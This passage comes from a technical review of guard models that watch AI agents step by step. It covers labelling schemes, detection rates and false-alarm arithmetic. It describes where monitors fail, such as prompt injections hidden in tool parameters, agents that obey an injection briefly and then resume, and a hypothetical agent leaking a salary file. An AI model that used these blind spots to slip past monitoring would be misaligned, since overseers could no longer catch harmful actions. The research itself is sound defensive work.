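| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose model | 22.2% | 11.5% |

Qwen3Guard flagged safe trajectories more often than unsafe ones. It flagged 43.7% of the unsafe ones at some point but only 24.4% before the harm occurred, so ignoring timing would nearly double its apparent success rate.

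StepSafe still outperforms StepGuard when their miss rates are about equal. A version of StepSafe that Gu and colleagues trained to interrupt less often missed 32.4% of unsafe trajectories and flagged 15.7% of safe ones. Given 327 pairs of safe and unsafe trajectories from the same task, the smaller StepSafe classified both correctly in 75.5% of pairs, compared with 36.4% for its base model. But two general-purpose models beat the 4B guard on both measures in the table, so training on step labels doesn't yet replace using a stronger model.

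### Experiments that change the unit

A clean test would run one guard on the same trajectories three times, scoring single steps, then prefixes, then complete trajectories, and compare recall at equal false-alarm rates. None of these four studies does that, but several of their experiments come close.

Lin and colleagues replaced DreamGuard's running summary of the history with a scorer that used only the instruction, the current observation and the proposed action. On a benchmark of security failures, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 73.7%, while recall rose from 77.2% to 100%. The scorer apparently couldn't distinguish routine actions from dangerous ones without the history. However, the change also removed the recurrent network and its prediction of the next state. The thresholds for both versions came from SafetyDrift, so some of the false alarms could have come from a threshold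 that transferred poorly.

A guard built for finished records seems to raise more false alarms when it has to judge every prefix, though this rests on a rough comparison of separate studies. Zheng and colleagues ran AgentDoG on finished trajectories from ATBench, a benchmark of agent records, and found 61.9% accuracy. If about half the trajectories were safe, the published scores imply that it flagged roughly 60% of the safe ones. Gu and colleagues ran what seems to be the same 4-billion-parameter guard on every prefix, and it did no better than chance because it flagged almost everything. The two AgentDoG studies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Detectors trained on complete FineHarm replies likewise raised far more false alarms on openings.

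Training on prefixes can also help a guard judge complete trajectories. When Zheng and colleagues added labels for intermediate prefixes while keeping the number of training examples fixed, accuracy on complete trajectories rose from 80.4% to 83.8%. These labels may therefore be worth collecting even for a guard that will only audit complete trajectories.

More detailed feedback isn't always better, though. Gu and colleagues trained the same small model with several reward schemes and scored each version by recall minus the false-alarm rate. One reward for the whole run gave 39.6 points. Rewarding each step and comparing it with all other steps in the task gave 34.8. Comparing each decision only with others made at the same prefix gave 41.2. The best scheme beat the whole-run reward by only 1.6 points, which could partly be due to chance.

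### Why step labels are hard

Suppose nobody outside the company can find the public link until the agent emails it to the client at step 34. There are then at least three defensible points at which the guard could step in. The risk became visible at step 24, when the salary file entered the folder. The agent broke the rules at step 31 by making the folder public. The last chance to prevent the leak was just before the email at step 34.

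Gu and colleagues record all three points: the signal, which is the first action that shows concrete preparation for the violation; the boundary, which is the action that violates the policy; and the last preventable step, which is the last point at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. The guard's correct response is "continue" before the signal, "ask" between the signal and the boundary, and "stop" from the boundary to the last preventable step. They exclude later steps from training.

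Lin and colleagues label the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome or transition. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't count. Annotators could reasonably choose step 31 or step 34 here. For the three benchmarks that lacked step labels, two people chose the same step in 80% to 88% of trajectories and were within one step in 90% to 95%.

DreamGuard also learns from the three steps before the hazard. A step d steps before the hazard gets the label exp(−(d − 1)/1.5). The table assumes the annotators chose step 31.

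| Step | What the agent does | StepSafe's target | DreamGuard's label for growing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | Gathers figures and draws charts | Continue | 0 |
| 24 | Copies the salary file | Ask | 0 |
| 25–27 | Formats charts | Ask | 0 |
| 28 | Formats a chart | Ask | 0.26 |
| 29 | Formats a chart | Ask | 0.51 |
| 30 | Formats a chart | Ask | 1 |
| 31 | Creates the public link | Stop | 1 |

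DreamGuard's rule labels the last chart the same as the public link, but gives no weight to copying the salary file, because the copying happened seven steps before the hazard. The rule works better when danger builds up over consecutive steps.

StepSafe's labels flag step 24, but they depend on hindsight because the labelling model reads the complete trajectory before deciding where the signal was. An annotator who doesn't know about the public link might see nothing wrong with the copy. A second model then checks each label using only the prefix. Gu and colleagues still consider the start of the warning period subjective, so they measure timing from the last preventable step.

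The choice of label also changes which guard seems better timed. Lin and colleagues count any intervention before the first hazard as a success, and on SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps early. A guard that stopped every task at its first step would score very well by this measure. Gu and colleagues treat an intervention two or more steps before the last preventable step as too early. StepSafe's 4B version intervened too early in about 20% of unsafe trajectories, one step before the last preventable step in 29%, and exactly on time in 30%. In the rest, it intervened too late or not at all.

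*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule for agents that work through a computer's command line. In malicious tasks, it labels only the critical steps that carry out the attack as harmful, and it labels refusals as benign. It labels every step of a benign task as benign. The rule spares annotators from judging preparatory steps such as creating an empty script, which looks innocent until the agent writes malicious code into it.

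Luo and colleagues trained an activation probe on these labels, and it averaged 97.3% accuracy on new tasks for three models. Leaving out the ambiguous steps probably made the test easier. The probe also flagged up to 96.8% of the steps just before a harmful one, but that test contained only such steps, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The rule also misses accidental harm. It would label the salary leak benign because the user's request was harmless.

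### Predicting a verdict and a location

After an attack, an operator needs to know where it entered and which actions to undo. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built a prompt injection detector that judges the whole trajectory and labels each step. A step can be benign, carry the injected instruction, serve the attacker's goal, or contain an injection that the agent resisted. The last label keeps the detector from treating every attempted attack as successful.

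DriftNet has fewer than two million trained parameters and reads the agent's log along with a list of the user's contacts, which can show whether a recipient is a colleague or a stranger. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested it on 12,536 synthetic trajectories with 71,024 labelled steps, keeping the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Its verdicts had an F1 of 0.983, and it found the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful attacks. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks.

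DriftNet caught 98.6% of attacks in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then returned to its task, while a simpler detector trained on the same data caught only 11%. A detector that relies on surface features can miss a leak if the agent behaves well afterwards.

These results are probably too optimistic for real logs. One generator produced all the data, and looking up the invented people and organisations is enough to classify 86% of trajectories correctly. The trajectories are also only 3 to 11 steps long, and finding one bad step among six is much easier than finding one among 400.

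### Why guards miss more in agent records

*AprielGuard* tested several guards on 4,326 simulated agent workflows, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Most guards caught far fewer safety risks in these workflows than in public benchmarks of mostly short texts.

| Guard | Recall, short texts | False alarms, short texts | Recall, agent workflows | False alarms, agent workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 94% | 18% | 25% | 2% |
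| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 86% | 14% | 46% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 86% | 13% | 86% | 83% |
| AprielGuard-8B | 89% | 11% | 77% | 2% |

Qwen3Guard flagged a smaller share of both harmful and harmless texts on agent workflows than on short texts, and it also got worse at distinguishing the two groups. Their average scores were about 2.5 standard deviations apart on short texts and 1.4 on agent workflows, by the normal-curve estimate used earlier. Granite Guardian kept its recall on agent workflows only because it flagged almost everything.

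The drop may not be due to dilution, because the workflows differ from the short texts in format and type of harm as well as length. They contain tool calls, system messages and intermediate reasoning instead of a question or a single exchange, and attacks can enter through a tool's parameters, the agent's memory or a message from another agent. AprielGuard's lead is also hard to interpret, because its developers trained it on agent workflows, while the other guards were trained mostly on chats.

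Tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that a guard's performance depends heavily on the kind of harm. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 77 on proposed actions in TS-Bench-Harm, an agent benchmark focused on harmful requests, but zero on TS-Bench-Dojo, which focuses on prompt injection. In both tests, the guard scored actions by agents that use tools, so neither the agent format nor the unit scored can explain the difference. A guard that looks for offensive or dangerous language has little to detect when the attack is a polite request to forward a file.

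Classifiers can also fail on short transcripts. Gu and colleagues describe their benchmark trajectories as short, yet Qwen3Guard missed most of the harm in them. To measure dilution in agents, researchers would have to put the same harmful step into workflows of different lengths while keeping the format and the kind of harm the same.

### False alarms over 40 and 400 steps

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. Under the OR rule, where one flagged step is enough to interrupt a task, it interrupts 18% of harmless 40-step tasks and 87% of harmless 400-step tasks. To interrupt only 1% of harmless tasks, its per-step false-positive rate would have to be about 0.025% for 40 steps and 0.0025% for 400.

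Current guards are much less accurate than that. StepSafe's 4B version flagged 20% of safe trajectories in the benchmarks. If those trajectories average about seven steps, as the labelled training trajectories do, and the guard makes independent mistakes at the same rate per step, it would interrupt over 70% of harmless 40-step tasks.

If the guard ends a task after a false alarm, the user loses the earlier work and may be left with half-moved files or an incomplete order. Pausing the task for a person to approve preserves the work, but the same task can be interrupted again. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per step, 1,000 harmless 40-step tasks would produce about 200 approval requests, which would take about 17 hours to review at five minutes each. The same number of 400-step tasks would produce about 2,000 requests and take 167 hours, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may start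 approving everything.

Zheng and colleagues tested how StepGuard affects a working agent on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with benign ones. StepGuard cut the agent's score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also reduced completion of benign tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%, so the agent finished about a quarter fewer of them.

Whether interrupting harmless tasks is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the harm is. If one 40-step task in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches 80% of those, it interrupts about 230 harmless tasks for every harmful one it stops. That could be worth it for an agent that controls a company's payments, but not for one that renames photographs.

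An operator can reduce the number of checks by scoring only the steps that can send, publish, pay or delete something, while still giving the guard the full prefix each time. If only 5 of the 40 steps can do so, the guard would interrupt 2.5% of harmless tasks instead of 18% at the same per-step false-positive rate, and it would still check the public link at step 31. This works best when each tool has a known effect. On a command line, an agent can run a script that deletes files under an unrelated name, so the operator would have to inspect the script or score that step too.
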